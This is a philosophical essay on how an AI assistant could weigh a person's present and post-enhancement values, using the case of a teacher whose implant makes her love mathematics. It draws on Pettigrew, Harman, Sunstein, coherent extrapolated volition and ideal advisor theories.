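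Someone who changes to get a better life might not benefit from the change. Bostrom imagines Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Haydn had the better life. If becoming Haydn would erase everything that made him Bloggs, he might gain nothing. Bostrom thinks radical enhancement can avoid this problem, most clearly when it is gradual, the person freely chooses each step, and she keeps her old abilities, her relationships and many of her basic desires. Mara would keep her memories, but the implant would work all at once and remove the desire at the centre of her working life.

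That loss also weakens her claim to be one of Mill's competent judges, who must be "equally susceptible to both classes of pleasures". The mathematician remembers teaching but no longer cares whether a child learns to read, so she can't feel what once made it worth 10. Her preference would be much better evidence if the implant had added a love of mathematics without removing her love of teaching.

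### The "as judged by themselves" test

Governments face a version of this problem when they influence people's choices. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended policies that steer people without removing options, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme they can leave. Their test is whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets this as whether the person would approve if asked after the nudge, with all the evidence, plenty of time and no biases. He adds that the person should be asked about the nudge as well as the choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

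Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds the test easy to apply when people already know what they want. A heart patient who forgets his pills is glad to get text messages from his doctor, and a smoker who wants to quit is glad to see frightening pictures on the packet. The test is harder to apply to an employee whose company puts her in a cheap health plan by default. She likes it and doesn't want to switch, but she would have liked an expensive plan just as much if the company had put her in one.

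Sunstein concedes that the test can't choose between the two plans. He thinks someone must ask directly which plan is better for her, or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. The test can still rule out some nudges. If a cafeteria moves the salads to the front and people eat them but don't enjoy them, the nudge fails the test. Sunstein also recalls the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, and admits that approval produced by changing people's preferences is not entirely comforting.

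Transformative choices make the problem worse. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Sunstein raised this point in a 2019 paper, and he illustrates it with someone who prefers to remain childless but knows that adopting a child would reverse that preference. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad of it, so the nudge passes when judged by his later preferences. But the government has steered him towards something he did not want and relied on the adoption to make him want it.

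Paul and Sunstein's later paper, *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), concludes that the test gives no single answer for such choices, because people might be happy with either option. With the implant, Mara will prefer the enhanced life, and without it she will go on preferring teaching. The test therefore favors the operation if the AI helps her get it, and staying a teacher if it doesn't. Paul and Sunstein suggest that comparing welfare directly might settle such cases, although measuring two very different lives on one scale may be impossible.

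Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, read the 2019 paper differently, as a defence of relying on approval after the event, and object that this would permit manipulation. They discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, which reportedly left them just as satisfied. Its proponents thought large plates distorted people's sense of a portion. Fabian and Dold reply that small plates may distort it too, by making a small portion seem normal, and that one can't tell from customers' satisfaction which plate introduced the bias.

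They would rely instead on what they call agentic preferences, which people form by trying out a way of life, noticing how it feels and adjusting. Someone who hopes to become an astronaut may find that she keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course, and so decide on a research career. Mara's love of mathematics did not begin this way, but she could test it the same way over several years at the institute.

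### Why "I'll be glad I did it" can mislead

People use the same reasoning on themselves. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. Harman (2009), in *I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, sets out the argument behind such decisions:

1. If I do this, I will later be glad that I did, and my gladness will be reasonable and not the result of misleading evidence.
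2. If I will later reasonably prefer something, and will be no worse at knowing or judging things by then, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to do this.
4. So I should do it.

Pettigrew gives a version of one of her counterexamples. Deborah has decided to have a baby but carries a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and her child will face no such risk, but it will be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. She should wait, even though if she conceives now she will come to love the child so much that she would not swap it for any other, and she will be glad she did not wait.

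The argument fails at step 2. Deborah would not be deceived or less able to judge later, and her gladness would be reasonable, because loving a child includes being glad that this particular child exists. But that reason does not apply while she is deciding, because there is no such child to love. Harman contrasts this with belief. It makes sense to trust a later self who has better evidence, because the truth does not usually change in the meantime. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom a person loves and who she has become.

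Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. She thinks she was right to work on her paper, because she would be glad only if working really was the better choice. Gladness is a poor guide when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone. It is also a poor guide when a person can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been, which is Mara's problem. Harman gives the similar example of joining the army reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being a little lazy and likes challenging authority, but the army would make her tough and obedient and make her value those traits. She thinks her future gladness is no reason to enlist.

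If Mara should choose whichever option she would be *more* glad of, she should get the implant, since the mathematician prefers her life by 18 points and the teacher prefers hers by only 6. Harman objects with the example of a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but the mother would love that child so fiercely that she couldn't bear the thought of it not existing. If she stopped at four, she would be only mildly glad. People feel more strongly about those they love than about having been prudent, so the strength of a feeling is a bad measure of the choice that led to it.

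A stricter rule would count a person's later gladness only if they would also regret refusing. Harman leaves open whether that rule is true. Under it, Mara's AI could not count her later gladness, because she would have nothing to regret if she refused the implant.

### Sour grapes and contentment with anything

The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after Aesop's fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form, usually without noticing, by coming to want only what they can have. A woman whose society bars her from university may sincerely say she never wanted to go. If policymakers counted only her satisfaction, they would have no reason to open the university to women.

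Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who tries both the city and the country and settles on the city has learned what she likes, while someone who always prefers whichever place she currently lives in has adapted. If surgeons could safely switch Mara's implant off for a month, the AI could look for the same pattern. If she wanted mathematics only while the implant was on, her preference would depend on the device. If she still wanted mathematics with it off, she would probably have learned something about herself. But she might return to teaching only because she could no longer follow the theorems, so the trial would not always give a clear answer.

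Mara differs from the fox because she could go back to the classroom but doesn't want to. Even so, her new preference may look worse from one point in her life than from another. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person judged from one time and unobjectionable judged from another, partly because experiences can transform people. As a teacher, Mara can object to becoming indifferent to children, and later, as a mathematician, she can reasonably see nothing wrong with it.

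The most extreme case is an implant that makes its owner rate any life she has at 20. An AI guided only by later approval would recommend it to everyone, because few other changes could win as much approval. Once she had the implant, the AI would have no reason to help her do anything in particular, since she would rate a life of folding boxes as highly as one of proving theorems.

The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that would change what the philosopher Richard Arneson cares about and leave him better off on every general measure of subjective well-being. If subjective well-being is all that matters, he should take it. His beliefs would be accurate and his relationships real, so he would not be deceived. Anyone who thinks he should refuse must therefore hold that his present attachments matter in a way that equal or greater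 satisfaction can't replace.

### Requiring approval before and after

The obvious fix is to require the person's approval both before and after. This rules out the government's nudge towards adoption, because the childless man would have objected beforehand. It also rules out Deborah's conceiving now and the implant that makes people content with anything (unless they already wanted to be like that). It rules out Mara's implant too, if she understands that it would probably end her love of teaching and rejects it for that reason.

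But approval beforehand has to be informed. Mara's original request would have met the requirement of prior approval, even though it rested on a mistake about her ends. Pettigrew's hypothetical version of the question deals with this because it is about what she would say if she had all the evidence. However, nobody has that evidence for the first person to receive an enhancement.

The requirement is also too strict for ordinary influences, since nobody needs a bigot's permission to be a good neighbour to him, even if that might change his views. It makes more sense when someone proposes to act directly on a person's brain, particularly if that person can't undo the result.

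Requiring both selves to approve the change gives each a veto, so the present self usually gets her way. The requirement can still allow a bad choice. Pettigrew shows that someone can prefer a choice both before and after making it and yet end up valuing her whole life much less, which is one reason he weighs the selves' scores against each other.

### Obeying the later self

These objections apply to using the enhanced Mara's future approval to justify creating her. They don't show that the AI should ignore her once she exists.

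Suppose Deborah ignores the advice to wait and conceives straight away. Ten years later, it would be cruel to tell her to care less about her daughter because she should have waited. Her love gives her strong reasons to look after the child, even though it gave her no reason to conceive. Similarly, even if Mara's AI was wrong to help her get the implant, it should not try to correct its mistake by keeping her in a classroom she has stopped caring about.

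The AI should also obey her if someone else wrongfully caused the change. If the manufacturer secretly designed the implant to make her love mathematics, she deserves to be told, and she may want compensation or a way to reverse it. She may also decide to stay as she is, and taking that decision away from her would wrong her again. The law should deter manufacturers from doing this by punishing them, and it should not accept her contentment as a defence.

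The case for obedience is weaker when the change has damaged a person's ability to give instructions. Harman mentions a drug that would warp a person's perceptions so that she happily made choices that seriously harmed her. An AI serving someone on that drug should correct her false beliefs and delay anything dangerous, as it would for any badly confused person. A person who is content with anything poses a different problem, because she would agree to whatever the AI or a swindler suggested. Her agreement would not protect her, so the AI would have to look after her health, money and friendships without relying on her to complain.

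Obeying the enhanced Mara also doesn't require the AI to act on her advice for other people. Suppose she tells it to persuade her sister to have the same operation, because she is so glad she had it. Harman discusses a similar argument by some deaf adults, who are reasonably glad that nobody cured them as babies and conclude that nobody should cure deaf babies now. She replies that their gladness can be entirely reasonable without settling what parents should do, because it depends on the lives these adults have lived, and the babies have not yet lived such lives. Her separate claim that it is worse to be deaf than to hear is controversial, but this reply doesn't depend on it. Mara's AI can truthfully tell her sister that Mara is happy with the implant, but it should add that Mara would probably have been happy without it.

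## Weighing earlier and later selves against each other

The AI ignores the mathematician's score of 20 if it uses only Mara's present values, and the teacher's score of 10 if it uses only her enhanced values. Pettigrew thinks both scores should count, because a person who makes a life-changing decision makes it for all her past, present and future selves.

### Deciding on behalf of every self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) compares a person to a corporation with a succession of chief executives. Mara's present self is the current chief executive, but she decides for her earlier and later selves too. Their values differ, so she is much like the head of a campaign group whose members disagree about its aims.

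Each self gives a score to the whole of a possible life, including the parts before and after her own time. The score to act on is the weighted sum

U(L) = w₁u₁(L) + w₂u₂(L) + … + wₙuₙ(L)

where u₁(L) is the score that the first self gives to life L, w₁ is her weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the chooser doesn't know which life an option will bring, she works out the expected value of U(L), using only the probabilities she believes now, because her present beliefs should already reflect whatever she learned in the past.

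Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from people's views than necessary. Suppose three friends score the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and a game of darts at 6, 9 and 3. Scoring the cinema at 6 and darts at 1 would be a poor compromise, because scores of 6 and 4 are closer to all three friends' views. He proves that, on the standard measure of distance, any compromise that isn't a weighted average has an alternative that is closer to everyone. The proof doesn't determine which weights to use.

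### Two prospective parents

In his article on nudging, Pettigrew applies the rule to two people deciding whether to adopt a child, in cases he calls Happy Parent and Unhappy Parent. In both, someone who stays childless keeps the scores from before.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
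| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose each of them gives the present self a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4. For Happy Parent, adopting scores

3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38

and staying childless scores 12, so adopting is better even though the present self would rather not. For Unhappy Parent, adopting scores

3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99

and staying childless scores 120, so it is better not to adopt.

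The Unhappy Parent case shows what is wrong with relying on approval before and after a change. Before adopting, a woman scores parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. Afterwards, she scores them at 12 and 8. If she stayed childless, she would always slightly regret it. Every self therefore approves of adopting, yet adopting gives her a life she scores at 12 while living it, when she could have had one she scored at 120. Pettigrew credits the philosopher Krister Bykvist with another version of the case.

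The approval test goes wrong by comparing 12 with 8, because both scores come from the same disappointed parent. Pettigrew instead compares how each life looks to the person living it. He defends this with a choice between two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and then you eat the chocolate. On either menu you will prefer chocolate to lemon, but the first menu is plainly better. This is convincing for desserts, where the score measures enjoyment. It is less convincing for a teacher who wants children to learn to read, since she would not accept a concern that is easier to satisfy as a substitute.

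Both verdicts depend on the weights. If w is the weight on the future self, Happy Parent should adopt when 8(1 − w) + 128w is more than 12, which requires w to be above 4/120, or about 0.033. Unhappy Parent should adopt only when 128(1 − w) + 12w is more than 120, which requires w to be below 8/116, or about 0.069. Someone who gave the future self a weight of 0.05 would therefore adopt in both cases.

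The verdict on Happy Parent is also awkward for Pettigrew, because his own test now permits the government nudge towards adoption that he objected to. He can reply that the test permits the nudge only because the weights are the person's own, and that the nudge must also pass the test afterwards. It does pass, because a parent who by then gives the parent self a weight of 3/4 scores adoption at 98. But anyone who objected to the government's interference may still object.

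### How much weight each self deserves

Pettigrew thinks the chooser must normally give every self some weight, because she is choosing for the whole person. She may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices she benefits from, or to future selves whom the decision will affect most. Beyond that, she may favour selves she feels close to because they share her memories or values, or she may divide the weight as equally as she can.

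He doesn't require equal weights, partly because a person could feel alienated from decisions that gave a barely recognisable self fifty years away as much say as her present self. Equal weights would also make it too easy to abandon one's values. For example, someone might be able either to reform an oppressive society or to train herself to like it. Her past and present selves score life under the oppression at 2, and all her selves would score life after the reform at 6. If a future self who had learned to like the oppression scored it at 15, then with equal weights that option would average (2 + 2 + 15)/3, or about 6.3, against 6 for reform, and she should give up on reform.

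Pettigrew allows the chooser to give no weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. A vegetarian who finds eating meat abhorrent can ignore what her meat-eating past self wanted. He thinks the chooser has a duty to include every self because they all belong to the same person, but that abhorrent values cancel this duty. This lets the chooser exclude the future self who likes oppression, but it relies on her own moral judgment. A bigot offered a drug that would make him kinder might find tolerance abhorrent and exclude his kinder self. If an AI decided which values were abhorrent, the weights would no longer be the person's own.

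In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory has limited practical use because it constrains the weights given to earlier and later selves so little. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit, since he can reasonably give less weight to a distant self with such different values. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning she should choose the portraits, although her later values seem morally better and arguably deserve more weight for that reason.

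Pettigrew could add moral quality to his list of considerations without changing the formula. But the formula works with so many lists that it gives no way to identify the right one. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

### The weight at which Mara's choice flips

The formula can at least show Mara what her choice depends on. Suppose that the scores in her table stand for whole lives. With weight w on her enhanced self, the enhanced life scores

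4(1 − w) + 20w

and teaching scores 10. The implant is better when w is more than 6/16, or 0.375. Equal weights favour it by 12 to 10, while weights of 3 to 1 in favour of her present self count against it, by 10 to 8.

Teaching stays at 10 because only selves who exist in a life score it. If Mara remains a teacher, the mathematician who would score teaching at 2 never exists. A simpler mix would still count that 2, which is why teaching scored 6 with equal weights when the four rules were introduced. On the simpler mix, the verdict flips at a weight of 0.25. Pettigrew's version seems better here, since someone who never exists can't be dissatisfied with Mara's career.

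However, his rule still counts a 20 that only the implant would create, so it could also favour the device that makes its owner content with any life. Mara can limit this problem by giving such a self little weight, but she has to choose to do so.

The weights also affect how much risk she should accept. Judged by her present values alone, each year scores 13 if the implant leaves her ends unchanged and 4 if it changes them, so she could accept a chance p of changed ends of up to one third. With a weight of 1/4 on the enhanced self, the changed life scores 8, so the implant is worth having if 13(1 − p) + 8p is more than 10, which holds for p up to 0.6.

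After the operation, both selves exist whatever Mara does next, so the value of 2 that the mathematician gives to teaching now counts. If v is the weight on the earlier self, returning to teaching scores 10v + 2(1 − v) and joining the institute scores 4v + 20(1 − v). Teaching scores higher only if v is more than 0.75. The teacher's savings paid for the implant, and Pettigrew would say that Mara may owe her earlier self something for that, but hardly three quarters of the weight in decisions about her career.

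The earlier self could still change the outcome of a smaller decision. Suppose the teacher scores continued payments to the school library at 5 and the mathematician scores them at −1, with 0 for stopping. Then paying scores higher than stopping if the teacher's weight is above 1/6. The AI can point this out to Mara, but if she still tells it to stop, it should stop.

The weights will probably shift too, because at each stage of life people tend to favour their current self. Pettigrew accepts that this can be expensive. Someone who prefers one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon might pay for a ticket to the first and then pay again to swap it. He denies that she is irrational, since she may never face such a pair of offers and no other set of preferences would always serve her better. An AI that expects Mara's preferences to shift can still save her money, for instance by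 advising her not to sign a ten-year lease beside the school just before the operation.

### Stronger feelings and longer lives

Radical enhancement could greatly increase the later self's scores. If the enhanced Mara felt everything ten times as intensely, she would score her life at 200, and the implant would be better whenever her later self's weight exceeded 6/196, or about 0.03. Mara could justify staying a teacher only by giving her later self less weight than that. After the operation, she could justify returning to teaching only by giving her earlier self more than about 97% of the weight.

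In discussing Fernando, Pettigrew replies that as a future self's wishes become more extreme, they also move further from the chooser's own, so she should give that self less weight. He thinks the two effects balance out, but they do so only if the weight shrinks fast enough, and he gives no rate. For Mara, the weight must fall below 0.03 when the later score is 200, and below 0.003 when it is 2,000. Shrinking the weight can also penalise a harmless change. If an implant made Mara love teaching ten times as much, her later self would want the same things she wants now, but by this measure of distance that self would deserve less weight.

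An enhanced Mara might also live far longer. If each year counts as a separate self with equal weight, a thousand future mathematicians will far outweigh the one present teacher. To keep the mathematicians' combined share of the total weight to 0.375, Mara would have to count her present self about 1,700 times as heavily as any one of them.

Making the weights add up to 1 causes trouble when lives differ in length. Suppose Mara could live another 40 years, with every yearly self scoring her life at 10, or another 1,000 years, with the first 40 selves scoring it at 10 and the rest at 9. With equal weights, the longer life averages 9.04, so the rule ranks it below the 40-year life. Adding up the scores without averaging avoids this, because the longer life totals 9,040 and the shorter one 400. But it would also rank 1,000 years that every self scored at 1 above the 40-year life. The same difficulty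 arises in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, and Pettigrew acknowledges the connection. His assumption that the weights add up to 1 causes no problem in the parent cases, where each possible life contains the same number of selves, but he says it may be implausible in others.

### Putting two selves on one scale

These sums assume that a point is worth the same to both Maras. Pettigrew measures one person's scores by the gambles she would accept. If her worst outcome is set at 0 and her best at 100, an outcome scores 60 when she is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. But the choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, so doubling all of the mathematician's scores would still describe her choices correctly, and it would cut Mara's threshold from 0.375 to 0.167.

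This also makes it hard to say what it means to feel everything ten times as intensely. Multiplying all of someone's scores by ten doesn't change which gambles she would take, so we can't detect the difference from her choices alone. In 2015, the philosopher R. A. Briggs raised the problem of comparing one person's selves, and Pettigrew considers several solutions.

- The zero-one rule gives every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. If the two lives in Mara's table were the best and worst that either self could imagine, the enhanced life would score w and teaching would score 1, so the implant could never win. Pettigrew rejects the rule because someone who imagined a new horror would thereby raise the score of a lemon ice cream. An enhanced mind that could imagine much better and worse lives would have this problem on a larger scale.
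- Another method asks someone to imagine being each self in turn and compare their situations. Paul's argument about transformative experience suggests that this fails in just the cases where people need it.
- A third method looks for things whose value has not changed, such as chocolate ice cream. But each self scores whole lives, and a whole life includes a career. Once Mara values a career in mathematics differently, she values every life that contains one differently, with or without ice cream.

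Pettigrew's own solution compares the change in how much someone values a life with the earlier gaps between her values for different lives. Suppose the enhanced Mara says that her preference for mathematics has grown by exactly as much as she used to prefer teaching to it. That gap was 6 points, so the enhanced life has gone from 4 to 10. A second comparison of this kind, about a different life, fixes her whole new scale to the old one. She only needs to compare differences between her desires, not sense their absolute strength.

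This is the most promising of the proposals, but Mara can make the comparison only after the operation. She must also remember how strongly she used to care, and the implant may have distorted her judgment of that. Before the operation, the AI could only collect such comparisons from earlier recipients, if there are any.

Mara can allow for this by using a range of scores. Pettigrew suggests representing imprecise values with a set of scores and drawing a conclusion only when every member of the set supports it. Suppose the enhanced self's score could be anything from 8 to 40. With a weight of 1/4 on that self, the enhanced life scores between 5 and 13, so Mara can't conclude whether it is better than teaching, which scores 10. With a weight of 1/10, it scores between 4.4 and 7.6, and she should stay a teacher. A person who gives her later self little weight can therefore reach an answer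 without knowing much about that self.

### When the AI doesn't know the weights

People rarely talk about how much their future selves should count, though their choices sometimes suggest an answer. Pettigrew says an outsider can use the person's own statements and past decisions as evidence, along with those of other people. If people tend to give less weight to selves they don't identify with, and Mara says she can't recognise herself in the mathematician, the AI has evidence that she gives the mathematician little weight. Her pension contributions are also evidence, but weaker, because they show how she treats a future self whose goals she expects to share.

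Often a person has never decided how to weigh her earlier and later selves. Pettigrew argues that a government's nudge can be legitimate in such a case if there is strong evidence that, on considering the question, she would set weights that favour the option both before and after the change. Otherwise the government would be shaping her ends itself, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He accepts that everyone has ends they did not choose, but he objects to a body with great power over her life choosing hers.

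The same objection applies to an AI that controls Mara's savings and calendar, and more strongly if the same AI advises millions of people. It should not fill in a missing weight with its own, even a supposedly neutral one, because equal weights would favor the implant and 3 to 1 would not. It also can't easily predict the weights she would set, because there are no statistics about similar people for a choice nobody has faced. Pettigrew defends using such statistics where they exist, arguing that predicting a choice does not make it less free.

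The AI can help Mara set the weights herself. It can first ask how much say she thinks the mathematician should have, then show her that the answer changes at a weight of 0.375 and how much that threshold would shift if the later scores are wrong. It should ask in more than one way, because people without firm preferences are easily influenced. Pettigrew cites experiments by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji in which people tended to choose whichever option they encountered first, though he warns that many such findings have failed to replicate.

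Mara may never decide exactly how much weight to give her earlier and later selves. The AI can still help her if she asks for the implant knowing the risk to her goals, since people make most big decisions without assigning weights. A guardian choosing for someone who can no longer say what she wants has to rely on what she said and did before. If that evidence doesn't show how she would weigh a radically different self, the guardian should avoid any enhancement that can't be undone.

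## Serving the values a person would have under ideal conditions

The idealised-values rule uses the scores of an imagined, better-informed Mara who may never exist, whereas the other three rules use the scores of a Mara who exists or who will exist if she has the operation.

### Imagined improvements and real ones

Mara's implant changed her goals by accident, but an idealised Mara has only the changes that someone expects to improve her judgment. A designer can therefore imagine a cleverer Mara who still loves teaching. The mathematician's score of 20 then matters only if the idealised Mara would care about it.

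Mara can also reject the judgment of an imagined, improved version of herself. If the AI tells her that a better-informed Mara would turn down the implant, she can ask why, disagree, and have the operation anyway. After a real enhancement, the Mara who existed before it is no longer there to object.

The difference shrinks as the imagined improvement grows. Yudkowsky described extrapolating a person's wishes by predicting what would happen if we inserted new knowledge into her mind, had her think for a year, and watched her opinions over fifty years of growing up. This is enhancement carried out in a model, and the extra thinking might make the imagined Mara lose her love of teaching, just as the implant did to the real one. If a real implant improved only her reasoning, her preferences afterwards would be good evidence of what an idealised Mara would want.

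### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do on behalf of humanity. The AI would act on what people would want under these conditions:

- Knew more: they have true beliefs, as Fred does once he learns which box holds the diamond.
- Thought faster: they have more time and more intelligence to think with.
- Were more the people we wished we were: they have the motives they would like to have.
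- Had grown up farther together: they have gone on arguing with and learning from one another. Yudkowsky does not want to know what each person would become "alone in a padded cell".
- Converges rather than diverges: where people's future choices are unpredictable, the AI leaves their options open.
- Cohere rather than interfere: the AI acts where people's wishes agree, counting strength as well as numbers. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%.
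- Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated: a desire counts only if the person would want it to count.
- Interpreted as we wish that interpreted: the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

The phrase "more the people we wished we were" makes motivational enhancement part of the procedure. In the case of Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI models a Fred with less hatred, finds that he is horrified by the plan to kill Steve, and concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. The AI thus acts on the wishes of an enhanced Fred, although the real Fred has not been enhanced. Yudkowsky calls what people are "human" and what they wish they were "humane", and he wants the AI to serve both.

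For Mara, this condition gives a different result from the implant. She wishes she were more patient and has never wished to stop caring about her pupils, so the person she wishes she were is a patient teacher. But a Mara who thought much faster might lose interest in teaching, and then two of the conditions would conflict. Yudkowsky's order of steps seems to favour the teacher, because his procedure establishes whether a person wants a desire included before it establishes what she would choose. If so, a new love of mathematics would count only if Mara wanted it to.

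Yudkowsky designed the procedure for everyone at once. He thought that giving each person her own extrapolated wish might be a reasonable final arrangement but a bad starting point, because no one could later correct the programmers' rules for how individuals affect one another. Mara's AI serves one person within existing laws, so this objection doesn't rule out an individual version.

### Yudkowsky's safeguards

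Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of a person's volition. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to her, spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. He wanted the AI to heed warnings more readily than recommendations, so all three would weaken a recommendation more than a warning. He thought that an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

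If spread and muddle grew too high, the AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down safely. The programmers could switch it off but not steer it towards results they liked. They could also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky worried that a judge shocked by the future might veto moral progress, since most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

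He revised the proposal within two days. He came to think that the rules favouring caution might make it too hard to replace a flawed first version, so he moved them to a list of features that humanity might choose later.

The caution is still sensible for Mara. If the AI predicts that a wiser Mara would bitterly regret losing her pupils, it has a good reason to slow down, but predicting that she would love mathematics she can't understand now gives it only a weak reason to encourage the operation. This favours whatever Mara already has, and Bostrom and Ord would ask for a justification. One is that she can still have the implant next year if she waits, but she may never be able to undo it.

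### Later views of the proposal

Arbital is a website where Yudkowsky explained his later thinking. Its entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three directions for extrapolating one person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, along with some added self-control. The entry acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. For example, Mara's wish to be patient should probably govern her temper, but it's less clear whether her ambition should govern her affections.

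The entry also recommends against making this the goal of the first very powerful AI, because terms such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values, and a developer would get only one chance to specify them. It suggests first building a more limited AI for particular tasks that reduce the immediate danger.

Arbital recommends that an AI not intervene where people's extrapolated wishes disagree. The AI should stop a machine from killing everyone, but it needn't settle which pizza topping is best. A single person's wishes can also conflict. Someone may prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, work out which the person would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Refusing to feed them until their preferences were consistent would not help. Similarly, the AI can protect Mara's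 savings and health, which both the teacher and the mathematician need, without deciding between their careers.

### Full information and the ideal advisor

Philosophers had developed a similar idea for individuals long before. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although they would be miserable together. To handle such cases, full-information theorists say that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew what her options were really like. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick linked what is desirable to what someone would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Richard Brandt held in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

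A fully informed version of a person has different needs from the person herself. If Mara wants to catch a train, she should look up the time, but a Mara who knew everything would have no wish to look it up. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what someone with full information would "want himself to want" in his actual situation. Philosophers call this imagined person an ideal advisor, who says what she wants for the actual person rather than for herself.

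Mara's ideal advisor would know what twenty more years in the classroom would be like, what the enhanced life would be like, and how the implant would affect Mara's goals. The advisor might want to spend her own time on mathematics because she already understands it, but her task is to say what she wants for Mara, a teacher who doesn't understand it.

Suppose she scores teaching at 8, because she foresees that the job will become more tiring, and the enhanced life at 7, because Mara had underestimated it. She would then advise Mara to stay a teacher, even though she knows that the mathematician would score her own life at 20. If she scored the enhanced life at 9 instead, she would recommend the implant. She could also suggest an option Mara had not considered. Mara wanted the implant so that she could teach better, and a year's training in how children learn to read might achieve that without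 surgery.

### Whether one mind could judge every life

Connie Rosati made two objections to these theories in 1995. The first, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, is that the advisor may care about things the actual person does not. The advisor must be able to empathise to understand how it feels to have a friend who freely points out your faults. If the actual person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not matter to her, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-lover would want her to. Mara could make the same objection to an advisor who has learned to love theorems.

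Rosati also argues that the advisor is impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity changes your tastes, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, and normally you can fully appreciate either life only if you are already a certain kind of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Mara's advisor must care whether a child learns to read in order to know what teaching is worth, but she must also know what it is like not to care in order to know the mathematician's life from the inside.

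Sobel had raised a similar problem in 1994. An advisor who has already experienced many first kisses can't know what another would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone. He also considered an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and remembers them all at the end. But suddenly remembering a life among thousands of others may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad. She might also conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, as someone might think they would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage. An advisor used to radically enhanced lives might pity Mara in this way, although Mara is content.

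Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply to an advisor who knows everything, so a theorist could settle for one who knows everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This weaker standard works well for ordinary choices and is easier for an AI to estimate. But it removes the advisor's knowledge of the enhanced life, which the unenhanced Mara isn't capable of having.

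According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also objects that a full-information account identifies a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If so, Mara's wish to be patient helps determine what her advisor recommends.

These objections count more against using a person's idealized values to define what is good for them than against using those values to estimate it. If no advisor could compare two lives, the definition doesn't determine which is better. An AI can still use a rough model of a better-informed Mara to catch ordinary mistakes, such as her belief that the implant won't change her ultimate goals.

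### Enoch's question

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks value comes from desire should idealise desires at all. In his example, we charge a watch's battery because a working watch tells the time more accurately, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct and we would have no reason to charge the battery. Similarly, improving Mara's judgment seems to make sense only if there is already a right answer for her to find, but full-information theorists say that her informed desires make something good for her. Enoch suspects that they idealise only because people's actual desires give embarrassing results. He exempts theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

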